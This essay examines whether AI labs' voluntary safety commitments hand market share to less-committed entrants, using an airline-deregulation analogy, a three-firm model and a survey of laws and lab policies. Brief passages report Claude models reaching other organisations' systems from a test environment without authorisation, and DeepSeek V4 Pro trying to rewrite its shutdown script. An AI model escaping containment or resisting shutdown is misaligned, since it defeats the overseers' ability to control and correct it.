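# Do incumbent AI labs' safety commitments hand market share to new entrants without them?

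## What have AI labs promised, and which developers have promised less?

A voluntary safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to test, safeguard, report on, restrict or delay its models. No law requires the promise, and no court enforces it as a contract. The leading developers have made many such promises since 2023, some alone and some jointly at the invitation of governments. Keeping them can be expensive, because a company may have to hire evaluators, use computing power for filters, turn customers away, or hold back a finished model while a rival sells its own.

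An established airline may be bound by wage and pension agreements it signed decades ago, and a new carrier without them can undercut it. Safety commitments might similarly hand the market for AI models to developers that have promised nothing. They might instead protect the companies that make them, or companies might revise them before they cost much. Which of these is happening depends first on what each developer has promised.

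A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. An *incumbent* is a developer with an established share of the frontier model market, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. An *entrant* is a developer that began selling or releasing competitive models after the incumbents were established, such as Elon Musk's company xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. An *uncommitted developer* has published no frontier safety policy and signed no safety accord, though laws may still apply to it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download. Whoever runs a copy can change it and leave out the developer's safeguards, so a promise to filter requests or cut off abusive users has little effect once the weights are public.

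These promises are weak. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI, from court oversight of sentencing software to the European Union's AI Act, and described the labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest in institutional design. Rost kept them in the sample because, in his view, they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. That slightly overstates their role now that some laws bind developers without their consent, but the commitments still cover much that the laws do not.

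### From pledges to frameworks

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, which Ee and O'Brien wrote soon afterwards, describes the terms. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, meaning attack them to find dangerous abilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as priorities. They also promised to protect model weights from theft, tell one another how users got round safeguards, publish more about what their models could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images.

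Two of the omissions that Ee and O'Brien identified matter for competition. The companies did not say how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model, so the commitments did not explicitly require them to delay anything. They also set no test for releasing weights, beyond promising to do so "only when intended". Meta was already giving away some of its most advanced models while most of the others kept theirs closed, and the commitments did not settle that disagreement. The commitments also applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company trailing the leaders had little to do at the time.

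Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. In September 2023 eight more companies made similar promises to the White House. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Several were not building frontier models.

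The promises became more demanding in the same month, when Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and tests its models for them. If a model reaches one of these thresholds, the company must have a stated level of security and safeguards in place. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Both frameworks are broadly similar to Anthropic's policy. All three documents have since been revised. OpenAI has rewritten its framework, and Anthropic had issued eight versions of its policy by late May 2026, including a full rewrite that February.

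AI safety commitments spread beyond the United States in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a policy with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. On paper this is the most demanding promise in the chronology, since it can require a company to give up a product. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese developer MiniMax. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments under a Chinese industry association, covering areas such as red-teaming and safety teams.

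Some companies have also agreed to let governments test their models before release. The newsletter Superintelligence lists agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and one between Microsoft and Britain's AI Security Institute.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The most recent joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Accord deals with the frontier models that companies are training and selling now. Its name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Webindia123's news-agency report, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), reproduces most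 of the wording but gives the document another title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The signatories, whom Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list by name, were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each company accepted four layers of control:

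1. Internal controls, which monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team, which checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
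3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the words about hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own testing incidents.

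The Accord creates no regulatory requirement. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that governments might eventually have good reason to make the four layers compulsory. Trump called the document "morally binding" and mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the pact as "deliberately light-touch", and Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, told reporters it was only "a start". Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised them.

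The way the accord was drafted makes a heavy burden even less likely. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg had the idea and sent round a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, while Huang gathered support among the guests. The resulting text had no penalties or timetable. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

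The six companies got deadlines two months later, on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. In early December 2026 none of the deadlines had passed, so the Accord could hardly have moved any market share.

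### Four kinds of burden

Promises of such different kinds will not all affect competition in the same way. It helps to sort them by how the cost arises.

In October 2024, Anthropic said the safeguards it was planning for more dangerous models included classifiers, which are separate AI models that read each prompt and each answer while the main model is still writing it. Every customer request then needs some extra computing power, so the cost grows with sales. Anthropic evidently considered this cost, because it outlined a cheaper method for a further round of monitoring, in which a small model scans the traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a stronger one.

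Anthropic's policy now involves Risk Reports on the models it has deployed, and since April 2026 the trust that helps govern the company has been able to ask for outside review of those reports. This is a fixed compliance cost, because the work is much the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The work also takes up skilled people's time. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days past the three-month limit, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

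Delay cost is the business a company loses because a commitment delays a model's release. On 28 September 2026, the day before the Accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber and colleagues report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". It is unclear whether OpenAI's written framework required the halt. A company may also stop a launch because a faulty product would hurt it, in which case the commitment adds no delay cost.

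The last burden is refusing certain customers or uses. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept protections on its technology despite pressure to remove them. The customer was the Pentagon, and the uses that Anthropic excluded were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A lab that refuses loses the contract and may face retaliation, which can be much worse than the lost contract when the customer is a government.

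Sorted this way, the Accord's commitments look light. An internal team, an auditor and a board committee are all fixed compliance costs. Monitoring models in use may add some per-use cost, depending on how each company does it. Nothing in the four layers requires a company to delay a model or refuse a customer. The signatories can also afford the overhead. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's prospectus for a stock-market listing laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. If safety promises are reducing these companies' market share, the more likely causes are their own frameworks and usage rules, which can require them to delay models or refuse customers.

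### Who has promised what

Being an incumbent or an entrant does not determine whether a developer has made commitments. xAI is an entrant, yet it has published a policy and signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the world's largest technology companies, did not sign the Accord, though both have their own policies and Microsoft has accepted government testing on two continents.

Most Chinese open-weight developers have made some safety commitments, but they have promised less than the American incumbents. Zhipu AI and MiniMax signed the Seoul text, which includes the duty not to deploy. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed the Chinese industry pledge, so strictly speaking they have made commitments too. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, comes closest to having made none. These developers have no published document with thresholds that outsiders could hold them to. A signature alone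 is poor evidence that a commitment burdens a developer. Mistral, Zhipu AI and MiniMax all promised in Seoul to publish a policy, but none of them was known to have done so by the end of 2025.

The table's policy column gives the year each developer first published a frontier safety policy. "None known" means that no policy was known at the end of 2025, though the developer may have published one since. The last column is current to December 2026.

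| Developer | Own policy | Earlier joint commitments | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | White House 2023, Seoul | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2023 | White House 2023, Seoul | Signed |
| Google | 2024 | White House 2023, Seoul | Signed |
| Meta | 2025 | White House 2023, Seoul | Signed |
| Nvidia | 2025 | White House 2023, Seoul (joined later) | Signed |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 2025 | Seoul | Signed |
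| Microsoft | 2025 | White House 2023, Seoul | Not signed |
| Amazon | 2025 | White House 2023, Seoul | Not signed |
| Mistral (France) | None known | Seoul | Not signed |
| Zhipu AI (China, open-weight) | None known | Seoul | Not signed |
| MiniMax (China, open-weight) | None known | Seoul (joined later) | Not signed |
| DeepSeek (China, open-weight) | None known | Chinese industry pledge 2024 | Not signed |
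| Alibaba (China, open-weight) | None known | Chinese industry pledge 2024 | Not signed |
| Moonshot AI (China, open-weight) | None known | None known | Not signed |

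## How could a safety promise cost a company market share?

The developers that have promised the most were generally the first to reach the market. Established American airlines were in a similar position after 1978, with their old wage and pension agreements. Economists have studied that case closely, and it gives some idea of how an old promise can make a company lose customers and how long the loss can take.

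### Airlines after 1978

Before 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes on domestic flights. Airlines competed through advertising and onboard service, and unions were strong. An expensive labour agreement did an airline little harm, because no rival could undercut its fares. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended that protection. The established carriers, known as legacy airlines, kept the cost structures of the regulated years. New carriers generally paid less for labour per unit of output and won passengers with lower fares, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Commercial Aviation* (2005).

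The usual measure of an airline's efficiency is its unit cost, the cost of flying one seat one mile. Borenstein (2011), in *On the Persistent Financial Losses of U.S. Airlines*, adjusted this figure for flight length and found that legacy airlines' costs were 30% to 60% above those of low-cost carriers for nearly the whole period from 1979 to 2009. GAO's *Commercial Aviation* (2004) put the gap at 45% in 2000 and 67% in 2003 for a flight of 1,000 miles. Part of that rise occurred because the calculation included what legacy airlines paid regional carriers to fly some of their routes, but not the seats on those flights. Without those payments, the average gap across all flights still grew from 1.6 to 2.5 cents per seat-mile.

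Contracts explain only part of the difference. Labour accounted for more than 40% of it in 2003, which GAO attributed to long-serving staff, pension costs and work rules. Much of the rest came from the aircraft. Legacy airlines flew older planes of more types. Their planes also spent longer on the ground because their networks relied on hubs, central airports where passengers change planes.

Borenstein was more cautious about labour. Southwest, the best-known low-cost carrier, paid its flight attendants, ground crew and pilots about as much as legacy airlines paid theirs. Its more flexible work rules let employees do a wider range of jobs. Borenstein knew of no study comparing full benefits, including pensions, and thought the cause of the cost gap needed more research.

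Low-cost carriers took market share slowly. By GAO's count, their share of domestic passengers rose from 23% to 33% between 1998 and 2003, while the legacy airlines' share fell only from 69% to 65%. The other six points of the low-cost carriers' gain came from carriers in neither group, two of which had closed down. These gains came twenty years or more after deregulation. Earlier low-cost entrants had rarely survived a full business cycle, even though low-cost carriers had a large cost advantage for nearly the whole period.

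Legacy airlines had other ways to hold on to customers. Borenstein lists frequent-flyer schemes, corporate discounts, and relationships with airports that let them deny newcomers gates and landing slots. Many passengers would also pay extra for a large network, but they became less willing to over time. The premium legacy airlines could charge over low-cost fares shrank by more than 60% in about twenty years, while their costs remained much higher than those of low-cost airlines.

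The contracts did the most damage when demand fell. Borenstein estimates that demand for domestic flights dropped by about 20% between 2000 and 2002, which included a recession and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He and Nancy Rose had earlier attributed the industry's volatile earnings to fluctuating demand and fuel prices, combined with fixed capital costs and labour costs that are slow to adjust. Several airlines had signed new labour agreements in the profitable 1990s. From late 2001 to the end of 2003, according to GAO, legacy airlines cut their operating costs by 14.5% but also their capacity by 12.6%, so the cost per seat hardly changed. Low-cost carriers expanded their capacity by 26.1% over the same period, while their costs rose by only 9.8%. Legacy airlines lost $24.3 billion in the three years to the end of 2003, while low-cost carriers made $1.3 billion.

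### How airlines got out of their contracts

Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code lets a company keep operating while it reorganises. With a court's approval, the company may reject a union agreement, change retirees' benefits and renegotiate with other creditors. United Airlines and US Airways both ended their pension plans in bankruptcy. The federal pension insurer took on $9.7 billion in claims, and workers and retirees lost another $5.3 billion in benefits that the insurance did not cover, according to GAO's 2005 report.

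Sometimes an airline could win wage cuts just by threatening to abandon its pension plan. Benmelech, Bergman and Enriquez (2012), in *Negotiating with Labor under Financial Distress*, studied wage bargaining at airlines, including those with underfunded pension plans. Federal pension insurance is capped, and the cap was $30,978 a year for a sixty-year-old in 2006, so well-paid staff such as pilots stood to lose a lot if their employer abandoned the plan. Airlines in financial distress could push these employees' wages down by 9.3% to 11.2% compared with their peers. Similarly paid staff at airlines without such pension plans did not accept cuts, which suggests that management's leverage came from the threat to the pensions.

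Bankruptcy was an expensive and unreliable way for airlines to recover. In the nine largest airline bankruptcies that GAO examined, unit costs fell in only five. Continental cut its unit costs by 35% during its first bankruptcy, while the industry's fell by 11%. TWA's rose by 5% during its first bankruptcy, and it was bankrupt again within two years. United had spent nearly $260 million on legal fees by June 2005. Of the airlines that had filed for bankruptcy since 1978, 88% were no longer flying.

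The survivors did become more competitive. CAPA's *US airline industry unit costs have become highly competitive post-Chapter 11 bankruptcy*, an undated trade analysis, finds that the gap between low-cost and full-service carriers is narrower in the Americas, particularly the United States, than in any other major region.

### A model with three firms

A small model separates the effect of cost from everything else that was happening to the airlines. Two incumbents and one entrant sell the same product. Each unit costs 40 to make, and the price is 100 minus the three firms' total output. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most profit, taking the other two firms' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition.

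Selling one more unit brings a firm the price of that unit, but it also lowers the price by 1 on everything else the firm sells. The firm therefore expands until the price minus its own output equals its unit cost. Put another way, its output equals the price minus its unit cost. Adding up the three outputs and substituting them into the rule for the price gives a price of (100 + the sum of the three unit costs)/4. If firm *i* has unit cost *cᵢ*, then:

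Output of firm *i* = (100 − 3*cᵢ* + the sum of the other two unit costs) / 4

When every unit cost is 40, the price is 55 and each firm sells 15.

Now suppose that both incumbents make a safety promise that adds 4 to each one's unit cost, perhaps because they run a filter on every request. Each incumbent sells (100 − 132 + 84)/4 = 13. The entrant sells (100 − 120 + 88)/4 = 17, and its market share rises from 33.3% to 39.5%. The price rises to 57 while the entrant's costs stay the same, so it also earns more on each unit.

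Each incumbent's market share falls from 33.3% to 30.2%, but its profit falls by a quarter, from 225 to 169. Market-share figures can therefore understate what a promise costs the company that made it.

But buyers may value the promise. A bank or a hospital might pay more for a model if its developer has tested it thoroughly and monitors it for misuse. If buyers will pay 4 more per unit for the incumbents' product, the extra revenue cancels the extra cost and the shares return to one third each. If they will pay 6 more, the incumbents sell 16 each and the entrant sells 14, so the entrant's share falls to 30.4%. The result depends only on the net burden *n*, which is each incumbent's added cost per unit minus the extra amount buyers will pay. The entrant's share is (30 + *n*)/(90 − *n*).

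The same formula for output covers some other cases:

| Who bears the cost | Each incumbent sells | Entrant sells | Entrant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 15 | 33.3% |
| Both incumbents, 4 per unit | 13 | 17 | 39.5% |
| Both incumbents, 4 per unit, and buyers value the promise at 4 | 15 | 15 | 33.3% |
| Both incumbents, 4 per unit, and buyers value the promise at 6 | 16 | 14 | 30.4% |
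| One incumbent only, 4 per unit | 12 and 16 | 16 | 36.4% |
| All three firms, 4 per unit | 14 | 14 | 33.3% |
| Both incumbents, as a fixed annual cost | 15 | 15 | 33.3% |

When only one incumbent makes the promise, it sells 12 and its share drops to 27.3%. The other incumbent and the entrant gain equally. A lab that restrains itself alone would therefore lose as much share to its established competitors as to newcomers.

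A fixed cost does not change market shares because it does not change the cost of supplying the next unit. An annual audit reduces a company's profit but gives it no reason to sell less, as long as it can afford to stay in business. Fixed costs can even protect incumbents if they keep small entrants out. Most of the White House Accord's burden consists of fixed costs.

The airlines' contracts created both per-flight and fixed costs. Pay scales and work rules made each flight more expensive. An airline also owed payments to fill an old pension deficit however much it flew, and these could use up the cash it needed to survive. In 2005 the GAO estimated that legacy airlines would have to pay at least $10.4 billion into their pension plans over four years, more than some of them might be able to afford.

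Delays and refusals do not fit the model well. The sales a lab loses to a delay depend on what rivals offer during those months. A lab that refuses a type of customer leaves that part of the market to whoever will serve it, even if the lab's costs are no higher than anyone else's.

Buyers in the model also switch companies more readily than buyers usually do. If the incumbents' unit cost is 45% above the entrant's, the gap GAO measured for airlines in 2000, the entrant gets two thirds of the market. In 2003, all the actual low-cost carriers together had a third of passengers. The comparison is rough, since the demand curve is invented and there were many more than three airlines. But it fits Borenstein's account of loyalty schemes and airport gates, and AI developers may have similar protection where customers have built their software around one company's AI model.

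### Four conditions

Safety promises will hand the market to entrants only if four conditions hold at the same time:

1. The burden is large. In the model, a promise that adds 1% to both incumbents' unit costs raises the entrant's share only from 33.3% to 33.9%.
2. Rivals escape it. An entrant gains nothing if the law, its customers or its own policies impose a similar cost on it.
3. Buyers do not pay for it. If they value the promise at more than it costs, the promise wins customers.
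4. The firm cannot drop it. Otherwise the company can remove the burden once it starts losing sales.

For some years the legacy airlines met all four conditions fairly well. Their costs were far higher, new carriers had not signed their contracts, passengers gained little from pilots' pensions, and only a court could release an airline from its union agreements without the union's consent. Even so, low-cost carriers took decades to reach a third of the market. An AI lab's promises would do comparable damage only if it were in a similar position, although AI customers might switch faster than air travellers did.

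### Where the comparison with airlines is weak

An AI lab's customers may well care about a safety promise because it concerns the product, whereas airline passengers had no particular reason to care about an airline's pension plan and placed almost no value on it. A company that handles medical records might want the testing and monitoring, while a security researcher whose legitimate requests keep hitting a filter would pay to avoid it. Buyers could therefore value a promise positively or negatively, and its value probably differs from one group to another.

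The airlines' safety obligations are closer in subject to the labs' promises than their labour contracts are. Deregulation freed fares and routes but left federal safety and operating standards in place, as GAO's 2004 report notes. Those standards were a common rule, binding every competitor at once, including the low-cost carriers. These carriers got their advantage from cheaper labour and keeping their planes in the air longer. Their success is therefore good evidence that private obligations can be costly when competitors do not have them, but poor evidence that a company loses customers by being careful.

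Airlines built up their cost structures while regulation protected them from cheaper rivals, and then lost that protection. AI labs, by contrast, were already competing when they made their promises. Each could avoid terms that looked ruinous, or add a competitor clause, which makes its obligations depend on what other developers do. These promises should therefore cost less than the airlines' contracts did. A lab could still misjudge what it will be able to afford. Several airlines signed labour agreements in the boom of the 1990s that they could not afford a few years later, and a filter that costs little relative to today's prices could become a serious expense if prices fall quickly.

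The biggest difference between an airline's contract and a lab's safety promise is who can enforce it. The airline's contract was usually with a union, which could sue if the airline stopped paying the agreed wages, and the airline needed a judge's approval to reject the agreement. Most lab promises lack these protections. A frontier safety policy is meant to protect mainly members of the public, who have no contract with the company, and the company can usually rewrite the policy itself. Exceptions include safety terms in customer contracts and published policies that a law makes binding.

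Otherwise a lab has to worry about its reputation, its staff and investors, and any internal body with power over the policy. Those pressures may make it keep an expensive promise. But the company can weigh them against lost sales every time it reviews the policy, and labs have already revised their policies. An airline had to go bankrupt, or come close enough to frighten its employees, to get comparable freedom from its contracts.

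## Are new entrants and open-weight developers free of safety obligations?

By late 2026, few of the incumbents' rivals were entirely free of safety obligations. California and the European Union had written some of the incumbents' promises into law, and several developers that once promised little had published their own safety policies. But the laws exempt many small or new developers, and anyone who releases open weights loses the ability to keep some safety promises.

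### Laws that apply without a promise

California's *SB 53* took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it annually (ZwillGen, *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation*, 2025). They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025).

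A start-up with less revenue is exempt from those duties even if its model is just as powerful. It still has to publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also covers releasing a model's weights, because the definition of "deploy" in CounselStack's copy of the statute includes letting other people copy or modify a model.

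SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published framework. This makes the company's promises enforceable, but also gives it a reason to word them loosely. The law doesn't require developers to get official approval before a release, and it sets no level of danger at which a release must stop.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law and adopted that law's $500 million revenue threshold. The change favours entrants, since a well-funded start-up can spend $100 million on training long before its revenue reaches $500 million.

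The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Below that amount of compute, open-weight developers are exempt from most of the documentation duties. A business that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so most companies building on open weights stay outside these rules.

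The EU also has a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models commit to a safety and security framework. A company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act.

| Law | Main duties fall on | Largely exempt |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers of smaller models, and start-ups with low revenue |
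| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same group, as amended | Much the same group |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue | Developers of smaller models, and most companies that adapt an existing one |

Thresholds based on computing power also exempt efficient developers. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, competed with the leading closed models of the time. It used 37 billion of its parameters for each token, or piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Developers have since trained much larger models, but they have also become more efficient. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model matched its predecessor's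 capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power.

For developers above the thresholds, the laws considerably narrow the gap in safety obligations with the incumbents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements in California and the EU, and keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond them. An entrant of similar size can therefore avoid only those additional practices.

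### xAI: late, then much like the others

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. It thereby promised a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. That month it published a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months but missed the deadline. In July it released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models in the world, without a safety report.

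xAI published its finished framework on 20 August 2025, together with a report on Grok 4. The framework sets out thresholds and measurements that xAI "may utilize" to manage risk (xAI, 2025). So for about six months xAI sold models near the frontier without the policy it had promised, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google operated under theirs.

On 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a new framework that it said complied with the law. Being a young company was unlikely to keep xAI under the law's revenue threshold, because it had merged with Musk's social network X that March and the law counts affiliates' revenue.

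The current version, effective from 30 June 2026, also follows the safety chapter of the EU code, the only chapter that xAI had signed. xAI (2026) now requires evaluations before public release and promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, so a failed evaluation could delay a model. It uses classifiers on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which adds a per-use cost. It also plans a full risk assessment at least once a year, which is a fixed compliance cost. By the time Musk signed the White House Accord in September 2026, xAI had accepted the same types of burden as its older rivals.

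xAI may still have weaker safety obligations than its competitors and spend less on meeting them. Its framework lets the company decide which risks are acceptable, and lists many measures only as things it "may" do. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave xAI's framework a D+ and those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+. It also gave xAI an F for current harms. Within weeks, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. This suggests that xAI had been spending less on ordinary safeguards than its competitors, though it doesn't prove that xAI breached its framework, which is mainly about catastrophes.

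### Meta after open weights

For years Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, as many entrants now do with theirs, though it was never a small entrant itself. It published its first frontier policy only in February 2025. That July it refused to sign the EU code, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Refusing may have spared Meta some paperwork, but it still had the same duties under the Act.

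In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights, and announced a broader and stricter policy in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires it to publish a report on every frontier release, open or closed, and to hold models back in some circumstances. Meta gives each model a set of simple hacking challenges, with ten tries at each. If the model succeeds at 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and runs harder, more realistic tests before deploying it. These extra tests delay the release, though probably not for long if Meta has them ready.

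The standard for safeguards is less demanding. Meta says, as an example, that it could release a model capable of helping with biological weapons if the model responded safely to at least 80% of the questions in one test set, and to 40% when users attacked the safeguards in typical ways. Such a rule may not stop many releases. In July 2026 the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated a new model "high risk" before mitigation. Meta added safeguards, concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower", and released the model.

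### What the Chinese developers owe

China regulated chatbots before either California or the EU did. Since 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to register the service in a process that resembles licensing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Officials registered 238 systems in 2024, bringing the total to 302. The process includes tests for political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. These tests cost money, and American labs do not face them at home. But the tests apply to services inside China, so a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers gets a product largely free of that burden.

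The industry pledge of December 2024 deals more directly with safety. The six commitments in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) cover safety teams, testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and research. Signatories include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which signed under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu. The Chinese text mentions "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" but contains no duty to withhold a dangerous model, so AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* overstates the similarity when it describes the pledge as closely mirroring the Seoul commitments.

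There is little public evidence that the signatories test their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to them, and only nine had one by launch. Companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The count also includes years when almost nobody published such results, and it has no American comparison. Even so, a developer that publishes nothing avoids the cost of preparing a report and the embarrassment of reporting bad results.

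DeepSeek has recently moved away from this pattern. It paid Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a fee agreed in advance to evaluate its V4 Pro model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings. One unfavourable finding was that the model sometimes tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down.

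About a week later, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its first policy on systemic risk. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns by comparing a new model with its competitors:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may release the weights once it passes the applicable safety assessment.
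- **L2:** It matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the frontier. DeepSeek must do further risk analysis, add safeguards and get approval from its new ethics committee.
- **L3:** It matches or beats the frontier. The committee must approve the release, and DeepSeek needs written evidence that the remaining risk is safely below its red lines.

DeepSeek sorts models separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model could therefore be L1 for biology and L3 for hacking (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

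The tiers work much like a competitor clause. If Moonshot or Alibaba releases a stronger open-weight model first, DeepSeek's own model can drop to L1 without becoming any safer. This is arguably reasonable, since one more model of a kind that anyone can already download adds little danger. But it also means that DeepSeek accepts a heavy burden only when it is ahead. DeepSeek will draw the ethics committee's seven or more members from its own teams and bring in outside experts only when needed. In the Yicai article *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) doubted whether companies would keep such self-made promises when they conflicted with commercial interests. On 5 December the policy was two days old, too new to have hurt DeepSeek commercially.

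The other Chinese developers have done less, or have published less about it. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba an F for its safety framework and Zhipu a D-, but noted that Zhipu was preparing a plan for existential risks. MiniMax has withheld some abilities from the public version of its new M4 model and plans to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The article also mentions new restrictions at Alibaba and Moonshot but gives no details. Even Moonshot, which signed neither the Seoul text nor the Chinese pledge, has to follow China's registration rules for its chatbot.

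### Mistral and the newest American start-ups

Mistral has more safety obligations than its lack of a published policy suggests. In July 2025 its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. A week later the company said it would sign the EU's code of practice. Signing commits it to a safety framework for any systemic-risk model, but the code does not always require a company to publish even a summary of it, so customers and competitors may be unable to tell how much safety work Mistral is doing.

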